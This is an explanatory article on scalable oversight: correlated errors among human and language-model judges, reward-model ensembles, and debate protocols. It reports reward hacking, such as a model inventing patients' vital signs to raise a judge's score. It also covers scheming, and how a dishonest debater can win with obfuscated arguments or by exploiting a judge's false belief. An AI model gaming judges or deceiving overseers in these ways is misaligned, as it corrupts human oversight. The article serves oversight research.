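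Limiting how far the output distribution can move also limits how common errors can become. If the new model is never more than k times as likely as the old one to write any particular output, an error rate of ε can grow to at most kε. Best-of-N makes an output at most N times as likely, so if the error rate starts at 1%, it stays below 10% with ten samples, but with a hundred the limit is 100%, which is no constraint. A quantilising agent might instead pick at random from the top-scoring tenth of outputs, which also caps the rate at 10%, but it will often pass up the best answer.

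Developers can instead collect labels for outputs the optimized model is likely to produce. Dandapanthula and colleagues bound the loss by the product of the optimization strength, a coverage factor and the error on the labelled outputs. The coverage factor is large if training could make the model favour outputs that are scarce among the labelled ones. They therefore propose labelling a sample, called the envelope, that gives extra weight to outputs a model might favour after training on any reward close to the current one.

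They tested this on trivia questions for which the user had suggested a wrong answer. The chatbot gave the wrong answer only 3.1% of the time, but an AI judge told to reward agreement overrated those answers, and optimizing against the judge raised the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the chatbot's ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, because nearly all the labels went to answers that were already right. With 256 labels from the envelope, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

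In a more realistic test, a model wrote clinical notes for an AI judge that rewarded completeness, so the model could raise its score by inventing patients' vital signs. Before training, 1.6% of its notes contained three or more invented signs. Another AI model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. After training, the share rose to 19.8% when the eight were ordinary notes and fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope. A third AI model labelled the notes in place of physicians, so the result doesn't show how well physicians would catch the inventions.

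The envelope also rests on the assumption that the true reward lies within a certain distance of the judge's. Dandapanthula and colleagues say that developers typically can't verify this. The labels must also be correct.

The same ambiguity affects a limit on wrong human answers in a debate, because the debaters influence which questions the human has to answer. It also affects measurements of ε, because an audit of typical questions can miss the ones an optimized system will seek out.

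## Errors that are independent of one another

An error bound limits how often one person is wrong. Developers who can't count on a low error rate often ask several people the same question and follow the majority, hoping the others will outvote anyone who makes a mistake. This works well if the raters' mistakes are independent, which is a demanding condition.

Raters are conditionally independent if, once we know the right answer to a question, learning how one rater answered tells us nothing about how the others did. If y is the true answer and x₁ to xₙ are the raters' answers, this means

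P(x₁, …, xₙ | y) = P(x₁ | y) × … × P(xₙ | y).

Working separately doesn't guarantee that raters' errors are independent. Two raters who never check figures will pass the same faulty summaries even if they have never met. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explicitly requires that errors by people who label texts come from pure mistakes or inattention, not from biases related to what the texts say.

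Even raters with no common bias can make correlated errors if some questions are harder than others. Suppose raters never err on half the questions and err 40% of the time on the other half. If one rater gets a question wrong, it must be a hard one, so the others are more likely to get it wrong too.

### What independence buys

Suppose five independent raters each err 20% of the time. The majority is wrong only when at least three of them are, which has probability

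10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

If eleven raters each err 20% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is wrong 1.2% of the time. If five raters with the same error rate always err on the same questions, their majority is wrong 20% of the time. The raters who struggle only with hard questions also err 20% of the time overall, and a majority of five of them is wrong about 16% of the time.

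Majority voting reduces accuracy when raters are wrong more often than right. Three independent raters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this effect among human annotators, whose judgments shift in similar ways depending on how common their target is. Crowds mostly made fewer errors than individuals, but larger crowds made more under the most extreme conditions.

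For averages of scores, a simple formula covers the cases between full independence and none. If each rater's error has variance σ² and any two raters' errors have correlation ρ, the average of n raters has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. That is the variance one would get from

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters, a quantity known as the effective sample size. At a correlation of 0.2, 100 raters have the averaging power of about 4.8 independent ones, and no number of raters can have the power of more than 5. Even this can be too generous, because ρ measures only how errors vary together. If every rater adds the same five points to every score, ρ doesn't register it.

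### Grading raters without an answer key

Independence has another benefit, which is that it lets a learner work out how accurate each rater is from how often they agree. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for this in 1979. In a simplified version, every question has a yes-or-no answer, and rater i is right with probability pᵢ whichever answer is correct. Let aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

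2 × (agreement rate of i and j) − 1 = aᵢ × aⱼ.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of questions, Ana and Cai on 66%, and Ben and Cai on 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying Ana's two products and dividing by the third gives the square of Ana's a, which is 0.64, so her a is 0.8 and she is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 70% for Cai. With only two raters, there would be one equation and two unknowns, so agreement alone would not determine how accurate each rater is.

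But 0.64 also has a negative square root. Ana, Ben and Cai would agree just as often if they were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. So the learner has to assume that raters are usually right, much as Blanchard and colleagues did for a single set of labels. In this example, knowing that one of the three does better than chance would be enough.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) covers the fuller model, in which a rater can have one error rate when the correct answer is yes and another when it is no. With three raters, the model has seven unknowns: how often the correct answer is yes, and two error rates for each rater. The raters' votes can form eight patterns. Because the frequencies of these patterns add up to one, only seven of them are independent. Those seven are enough to determine the unknowns, apart from the same ambiguity about direction.

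When the accuracies are known, a learner can do better than counting votes. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes the standard approach, which picks the most probable answer given everyone's votes. If yes and no are equally common, each vote in the example gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's accuracy. The weights are about 2.20 for Ana, 1.39 for Ben and 0.85 for Cai, so Ben and Cai narrowly outvote Ana when they both disagree with her.

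The formula gives badly wrong estimates when raters share a bias. Suppose Ana and Ben are each right 80% of the time but always make the same mistakes, while Cai is independent and right 90% of the time. Ana and Ben agree on every question, and each agrees with Cai on 74%. The formula then gives Ana and Ben an accuracy of 100% and Cai, the best of the three, only 74%. If the right answer is yes half the time, these false estimates fit the votes perfectly, so more votes would only make the learner more confident in them.

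A learner with evidence besides the labels can sometimes correct an error that all the annotators share. *Learning Supervised Topic Models for Classification and Regression from Crowds* (2018) describes a photograph that all three annotators mislabelled as "inside city". A model that also used the contents of the images still inferred the right label. *JABER* (2026) proposes a way to check labels that treats "the label is correct" and "the judges share a bias" as rival explanations of agreement among judges, and updates the probability of each as new judgments arrive.

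### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and it would help if models from different companies made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models make different mistakes on multiple-choice questions by looking only at cases where two models were both wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

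Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture and size. A model grading others tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Models can choose the same wrong answer because it looks plausible, so these figures don't show that they reason alike. Why they share errors makes little difference to a panel of judges, though. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right for only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

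Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score called CAPA:

(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

CAPA adjusts for chance agreement, which is how often two models would agree if they were independent and as accurate as they actually are. This adjustment prevents two good models from looking similar just because both are usually right. Among 130 models sorted into five groups by accuracy, those in the more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores with models from other developers.

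Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge answers from 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, the larger of two Qwen models marked 71% of the smaller one's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. The study is correlational because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

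### Nine judges and about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families on four tasks with 1,000 questions each. In the first two tasks, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or was neutral towards it. In the other two, they chose the more plausible of two explanations or the better of two chatbot replies.

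| Task | Mean correlation of errors | Effective number of judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted majority vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Chatbot replies | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

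On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors were independent, that figure would be about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly below a plain majority vote, although it gained 0.8 points on the explanations.

Flaws in the answer key don't explain much of the shortfall. For the first three tasks, the key was the majority view of 100 human annotators, and where that view is debatable, sensible judges will all be marked wrong together. But the effective number was still only 2.7 on sentence pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and it was lowest on the chatbot replies, whose answer key didn't come from that majority. Shared difficulty doesn't explain much either. At least two thirds of the shortfall remained even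 after Kohli adjusted in fine detail for difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed.

Average correlation also doesn't determine how often all reviewers fail together. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of serious flaws, and any two of them both miss 4%, as they would if their errors were independent. If the errors of all three were fully independent, 0.8% of flaws would get past all three. But with the same pairwise figures, that share could be as high as 4% or as low as zero.

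Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that pairwise correlations between models' errors don't determine how often all the models are wrong at once, then measured that rate with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, and any mistakes in the answer key would inflate it. If it is roughly right, no vote among these models could be right on more than about 95% of the problems.

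### Averaging reward models

Developers can also average the scores of several reward models, in the hope that when one overrates an answer, the rest won't. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models are unbiased, the result of training approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√n as the number of models, n, grows. If the models share a bias, they steer training towards the same flawed preferences.

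In practice, averaging helps a little. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models did better than single ones, especially if their members had been pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. But the models trained with these groups still earned undeserved rewards, because every reward model in the group had similar faults.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, tested every combination of five judges on mathematics problems, each with 32 answers written by a small model. Averaging all five judges' scores selected a correct answer on only 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than a typical single judge, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did no better.

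They also prove that, without outside evidence or a further assumption, the judges' scores can't reveal an error that all the judges share, because the scores would be the same if the overrated answers really were better. Developers often treat disagreement between reward models as a warning, but an error that all the models share produces no disagreement.

### How independent people are

People's mistakes seem to be less alike than language models' mistakes. Kohli estimated that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the first three tasks, roughly twice the figure for the nine AI judges. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Kohli counted the human majority as correct, so the estimate leaves out any mistake that most people make.

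*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three together provide about as much information as 1.2 models with independent errors. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the typical correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Surprising outcomes account for some of the models' correlation, because they give every sensible forecaster a large error in the same direction. The human figures also come from other studies, so the gap between models and humans may be smaller than it seems.

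Human raters share tendencies that matter for training. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that factual errors and inconsistencies lowered raters' overall scores much less than refusals to answer did. Raters also had trouble judging one quality at a time. When they saw a reply written for a different question, they reported more errors even of kinds that don't depend on the question. A fluent, confident reply with an invented figure may benefit from both tendencies.

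### When sound research adds up to a wrong conclusion

Correlated errors also affect decisions about whether an AI system is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a future in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of AI can be trusted. Someone has to combine that research into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that this assessment can be badly overconfident even if every study behind it is sound.

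They imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that a new system isn't scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that scheming initially seems as likely as not, and that each paper halves the odds of it. If the papers are independent, the odds fall by a factor of 1,024, so the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. But suppose there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers show nothing and the probability stays at 50%. The overall probability is then

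0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%,

about fifty times higher. Another hundred papers based on the theory couldn't bring it below 5%. Nobody has to make a mistake in any of the papers for this to happen, provided each one says that its conclusion depends on the theory.

Bowkis and colleagues trace correlations between errors to three sources: AI agents may share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and researchers share methods and concepts. Human research already has the last two problems. They expect AI research to be worse because its authors may be copies of one model, and because agents can produce so many papers that nobody can keep track of what depends on what. The dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't do so fails at once.

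Choosing a few important papers would simplify the calculation, but it would require trusting whoever chooses them. The problem also affects methods that split a hard question into easier ones. In the standard version of debate, for example, the steps form a deductive argument. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods have no satisfactory way to recombine uncertain answers whose errors are correlated.

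They don't estimate how strong these correlations are in real safety research. Kohli's and Chen's results make strong correlations plausible, but the models in those studies were answering set questions, which is very different from designing experiments.

### Whether diversity restores independence

The natural way to make errors more independent is to use different models, methods and reviewers, and some evidence supports this. Chen found that a varied group of models with less correlated errors did better than repeated answers from one model of similar quality. The most direct test, Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), measured how differently 38 models write by checking how well their replies to the same open-ended prompts compress together. Pairs that wrote more differently shared somewhat fewer wrong answers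 on ten unrelated benchmarks. Panels of five models chosen for this kind of diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels.

That improvement would reduce a 20% error rate only to about 18%, whereas five independent raters would reduce it to 5.8%. Using models from different companies helps even less. In Kohli's study, errors were almost as correlated between models from different families as between models from the same family (0.39 against 0.44), and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges from 2.2 to 1.9.

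The reply is stronger for research methods, because researchers can study an AI system in ways that differ more than two chatbots do. In the example above, suppose five of the ten papers rely on one theory and five on another, and each theory has its own independent 10% chance of being wrong. The probability of scheming falls from 5% to about 1%. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that both theories rest on a false assumption, such as that the system behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. That possibility alone contributes 2.5% to the probability of scheming. So diversity helps a great deal when it removes the assumption that would have made the studies fail together, and hardly at all otherwise.

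That assumption is hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record which claims depend on which others, with a probability for each, from safety engineering. Such a network would produce the 5% figure in the ten-paper example if someone had included the shared theory. They also propose testing AI agents on sets of correlated events whose outcomes researchers already know, to see whether the agents combine the evidence properly.

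Human reviewers might notice what AI agents miss, but Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels of people and models would be more independent. Spiro's results include a discouraging sign that human forecasters tended to err on the same topics as the models even before ChatGPT's release, perhaps because the models had learned from human writing. That comparison covers only five topics, so it is weak evidence.

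For ordinary questions, developers can measure how independent a panel's judges are by using questions with known answers, but they need many such questions. Afrin and Shihab's method for certifying a limit on the judges' error gave no useful result with 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, and they estimate that it would need about 100,000 pairs. A comparable test of safety assessments would require many AI systems that researchers had judged safe and a reliable record of which ones turned out to be unsafe.

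## True claims that are easier to defend than false ones

Adding judges doesn't help when all of them overlook the same flaw. Debate instead rewards a second AI system for pointing out the flaw. The judge may be too weak to find the flaw alone, but only has to recognize it once the second system points it out.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit before a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. After training, a debater can answer questions without a debate.

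"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, answer a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They stop when one of them can't think of another statement that would change the judge's mind, without ever discussing Bali's beaches or Alaska's weather in February. The full case for the right answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single branch. If both debaters are strong, they will have chosen the branch that matters most, so the result is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur Go player can compare two professionals by watching one game and counting the score at the end.

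### What has to be true for honesty to win

Irving and colleagues base the debate method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where this holds. The method also depends on three other premises.

| Premise | How a lie could win if the premise is false |
|---|---|
| The judge can settle the last small dispute | The judge already believes something false, or doesn't understand the point at issue |
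| Refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one | The honest debater knows that the answer is wrong but can't show where |
| The debaters are equally able | The stronger debater tells lies that the weaker one can't refute |
| Training leads to good play | The debaters learn bad habits, or forget how to expose lies |

Equal ability is the easiest to arrange, because one model can play both sides. Speaking first or last may still give one side an advantage, but developers can measure this and can cancel it by running each debate in both orders.

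Good play is harder to guarantee. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and get out of practice at exposing lies because they no longer meet any, so the first to start lying again wins. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains when this kind of self-play settles on the best strategy, although it had worked for Go and chess.

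### What a weak judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time to find out how much a weak judge could decide in the best case. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions on its own. If an AI system supplies an answer, the judge can also settle questions like sudoku puzzles, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. Each extra turn of debate lets it settle harder questions. With polynomially many turns, it can settle every question in the class PSPACE, which contains all the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

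Counting prime numbers is one such problem. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2^100, which is about 10^30. She also has to state how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong but the two counts add up to it, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After a hundred rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. If Alice's first count was right, Bob cannot win.

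The theorem shows that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play gives the right answer. It does not show that a person is such a judge. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge applies its rule without mistakes. Suppose the judge's only mistake about numbers below 10^30 is believing that 91 (7 × 13) is prime. Alice can then claim one prime too many and always put the extra one in the half that contains 91. Every other count she gives is true, so Bob has to challenge that half each time. The debate ends at 91, and the judge rules for Alice even though her claim is false.

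Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and list reasons why it might not hold for human judges. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They may also lose track of a debate that runs to a hundred statements, even if they could check each statement on its own. Proposed remedies include having several judges vote, training people to judge better, and finding out which kinds of question people can't judge.

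Their one full experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognize digits from a few random pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, an honest player argued for the true digit and a liar for a different one. They took turns choosing pixels to reveal to the judge, and couldn't falsify them. The honest player won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four, although the liar was credited with a win if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. When the liar didn't have to commit to one digit in advance, the honest player's win rates fell to 74.4% and 59.7%.

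Debate therefore made this judge much more accurate, but also changed which mistakes it made. With random pixels, the judge confused many different digits. In the debates, the successful lies mostly claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest player could not show the blank space that would have ruled out an 8.

### A flaw that neither side can find

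In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half is wrong. Unlimited computing power guarantees that he does, but real debaters don't have it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found that this limit causes trouble even when the debaters and judges are people. They revised the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win in their tests. For example, to stop debaters from making vague statements and deciding later what they meant, they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that hasn't seen the rest of the debate.

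They couldn't fix the rules to handle what they call obfuscated arguments, where both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong and that the argument for it must contain a flaw, but neither can locate it.

One of their examples, slightly adapted here, uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Quick tests prove that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into a million intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no divisor. The honest debater knows that exactly one of these claims is false but can't say which one. Anyone who could reliably find the interval containing the divisor could split it into a million parts and repeat the process, factoring the number after about fifty rounds. If the honest debater picks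 an interval at random, the claim about it is true 999,999 times in a million.

Now suppose that an honest debater gives a proof with a million correct steps, and a dishonest opponent insists that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge again sees a very long argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, and any step that someone checks turns out to be right. The two cases look almost the same to the judge, who will therefore either accept false claims along with true ones or reject both.

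Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that failing to find the false claim proves little because factoring is hard, whereas a mistake in an ordinary proof would be easier to find. But Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments without such a giveaway for every physics question they were studying, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

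Their recipe doesn't require much skill. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way, and keeps repeating the process. If the answer is wrong, the argument soon rests on many false premises, and the debater doesn't need to know which ones they are.

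Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments for comparison, and these didn't look very different from dishonest ones. About 30 claims covered less than half of each argument. The debaters' estimates for any single claim were never further apart than about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up unless it has many flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. If they are right, debaters with limited computing power will often find it harder to refute a lie than to defend one.

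One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can check, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) does. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

### Making the prover find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debate but changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to state how probable each one is. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They debate that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach something a person can judge.

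Suppose Alice makes the million claims about RSA-2048. Bob doesn't know which one is false, so he gives each a 99.9999% probability of being true. The expected number of false claims is then one, which is enough to defeat her argument. To win, Alice has to name a claim for which Bob's probability is clearly wrong, and she can't, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. Soundness means that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even one who uses obfuscated arguments. The estimator needs only about as much computing power as the prover, since it can work out its probabilities by repeatedly playing the prover's own strategy against itself. Completeness means that, under certain conditions, an honest prover can win against any dishonest estimator.

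The conditions are necessary because Bob can use the same tactic against a true claim. If Alice gives a proof with a million correct steps, the right probability for each step is 100%. Bob can again say 99.9999%, which is too low by 0.0001 percentage points. Human judgment isn't precise enough to detect such a small error, so Alice loses even though she is right.

### Correct arguments that are too delicate

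To win, an honest prover therefore needs an argument that small errors in Bob's probabilities can't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if small changes in the marginal probabilities of its subclaims can't greatly affect the truth of the original claim. A marginal probability is the chance that a subclaim is true, without regard to the others. An earlier version of the paper used conditional probabilities, which depend on whether other subclaims are true, and its main theorem was wrong. Three authors who joined later found and corrected the error.

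Suppose two arguments each have 100 true subclaims, and Bob errs slightly by giving every subclaim a probability of 99%. The first argument is unstable because its conclusion requires all 100 subclaims to be true. Bob's probabilities are compatible with a probability of zero for that conclusion, because each subclaim could fail in a different 1% of cases. The second argument is more stable because its conclusion requires only 80 of the 100 subclaims to be true. By Bob's probabilities, one subclaim is false on average, so the chance that 21 or more are false is at most 1 in 21. The second conclusion is therefore at least 95% likely, however the failures are related.

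Many natural arguments are of the first kind. A long mathematical proof fails if any step is wrong, and a part-by-part argument that a large program has no security hole fails if it is wrong about any part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a programmer in Alice's position should supply many tests, so that together they still make it likely that the code works, even if Bob doubts that any single test proves much. This is a good way to argue that a program usually behaves as intended, but it is less suited to showing that nobody could ever break into it, because an attacker needs only one case that the tests missed.

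Alice must also be able to work out the right answers to her own subclaims. Without this requirement, stability would be much easier to achieve, because mathematicians know how to re-encode a problem so that its answer is spread over a huge amount of redundant evidence. But no realistic prover could compute that evidence.

True claims that people know from experience may not be easier to defend than false ones. Barnes and Christiano note that experts can be justifiably 90% confident of many more answers than they could support, in a reasonable time, with an argument that a layperson can check. Similarly, an AI system that has learned to recognize right answers from its training data may be unable to determine whether the steps of an explanation that people would understand are true.

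A prover needs only one stable argument to defend a true claim, so it can ignore the unstable ones. If a true claim has no stable argument that the prover can find, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, and unavoidable, because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable. How much this limits the protocol depends on how many useful truths have only unstable arguments, which nobody has measured. The theorem describes a game in which Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob responds to it. It doesn't show that training will lead real systems to play this way, and it treats the human's answers as the truth.

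### Critics and AI judges

Early experiments mostly tested whether debaters could pass on information the judge lacked. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) had debaters argue about a passage the judge couldn't see. Debate helped judges more than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried tasks where weak AI judges could see everything relevant, and the gains were smaller or absent.

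Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the reason. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles whose answers a computer could check. A stronger model, the proposer, solved each problem and argued for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer.

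The judges' scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct solutions and wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. The solve rates in the table are how often each model solved the problems alone.

| Task | Debater (solve rate) | Judge (solve rate) | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
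| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points. In the three pairs that benefited, judges' approval rate for wrong solutions was 7 to 10 percentage points lower, while their rejection rate for correct ones stayed about the same. This helps training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for its mistake.

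The debater's advantage over the judge in solving problems didn't predict which pairs would benefit. Pairs benefited only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at judging solutions. These judges also checked the work much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated its opinion as testimony to summarize. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

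Elasky and colleagues' results support debate's practical value more than its theory. In theory, a weak judge can decide hard questions because each exchange narrows the dispute. But when they removed the rebuttals, leaving only the opening statements, the judges did about as well. They also let the critic agree with the proposer and didn't train either model to win. The experiment therefore shows that a second opinion helps some judges catch a model's honest mistakes, but not whether judges would still find the truth if a debater had learned to lie well.

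### Human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) made one debater argue for a false answer. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, taking three turns each of at most 100 words. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one debate or consultancy. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

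In the main experiment, 41.3% of the judges chose the true statement before reading a debate, and 57.6% did afterwards (p = 0.028). Consultancy made no significant difference, with 51.3% choosing correctly before it and 48.8% after.

These percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. The improvement is substantial, but the final figure isn't far above chance. If there were 92 judges, coin flips would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The evidence that debate corrected people's false beliefs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them reliable judges. Such judges could still be useful for training if their errors are random, but if the errors are systematic, training will teach debaters to lie about the topics that judges usually get wrong.

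Carro and colleagues also tested whether people who had read a debate did better on a different question about the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, which was not a significant improvement (p = 1.0), so the experiment gives no evidence that corrections carry over. Combining several people's judgments by weighted voting gave the highest human accuracy, 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debate.

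The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, a significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Both models began with far more correct answers than the people did, so debate had fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to overturn. None of the tested ways of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy. When panels of similar judges discussed a debate, minorities that started out right switched to the wrong answer more often than minorities that started out wrong switched to the right one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The opposite happened in diverse panels.

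### Whether truth keeps its advantage

None of these experiments involved debaters far more capable than people, and researchers disagree sharply about what would happen with such debaters. In August 2026, Irving, now chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, argued about scalable oversight at a conference with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warnings about AI. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that superalignment, or aligning AI systems much smarter than people, is beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. Their dispute is about more than debate, since institutions could fail to use even a sound method carefully.

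The argument that truth keeps its advantage depends on how capable the debaters are relative to each other, not to the judge. A more capable liar faces a more capable opponent. The liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent only has to find one flaw that the judge can recognize. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' soundness guarantee likewise requires the opponent to have computing power comparable to the liar's, however much that is.

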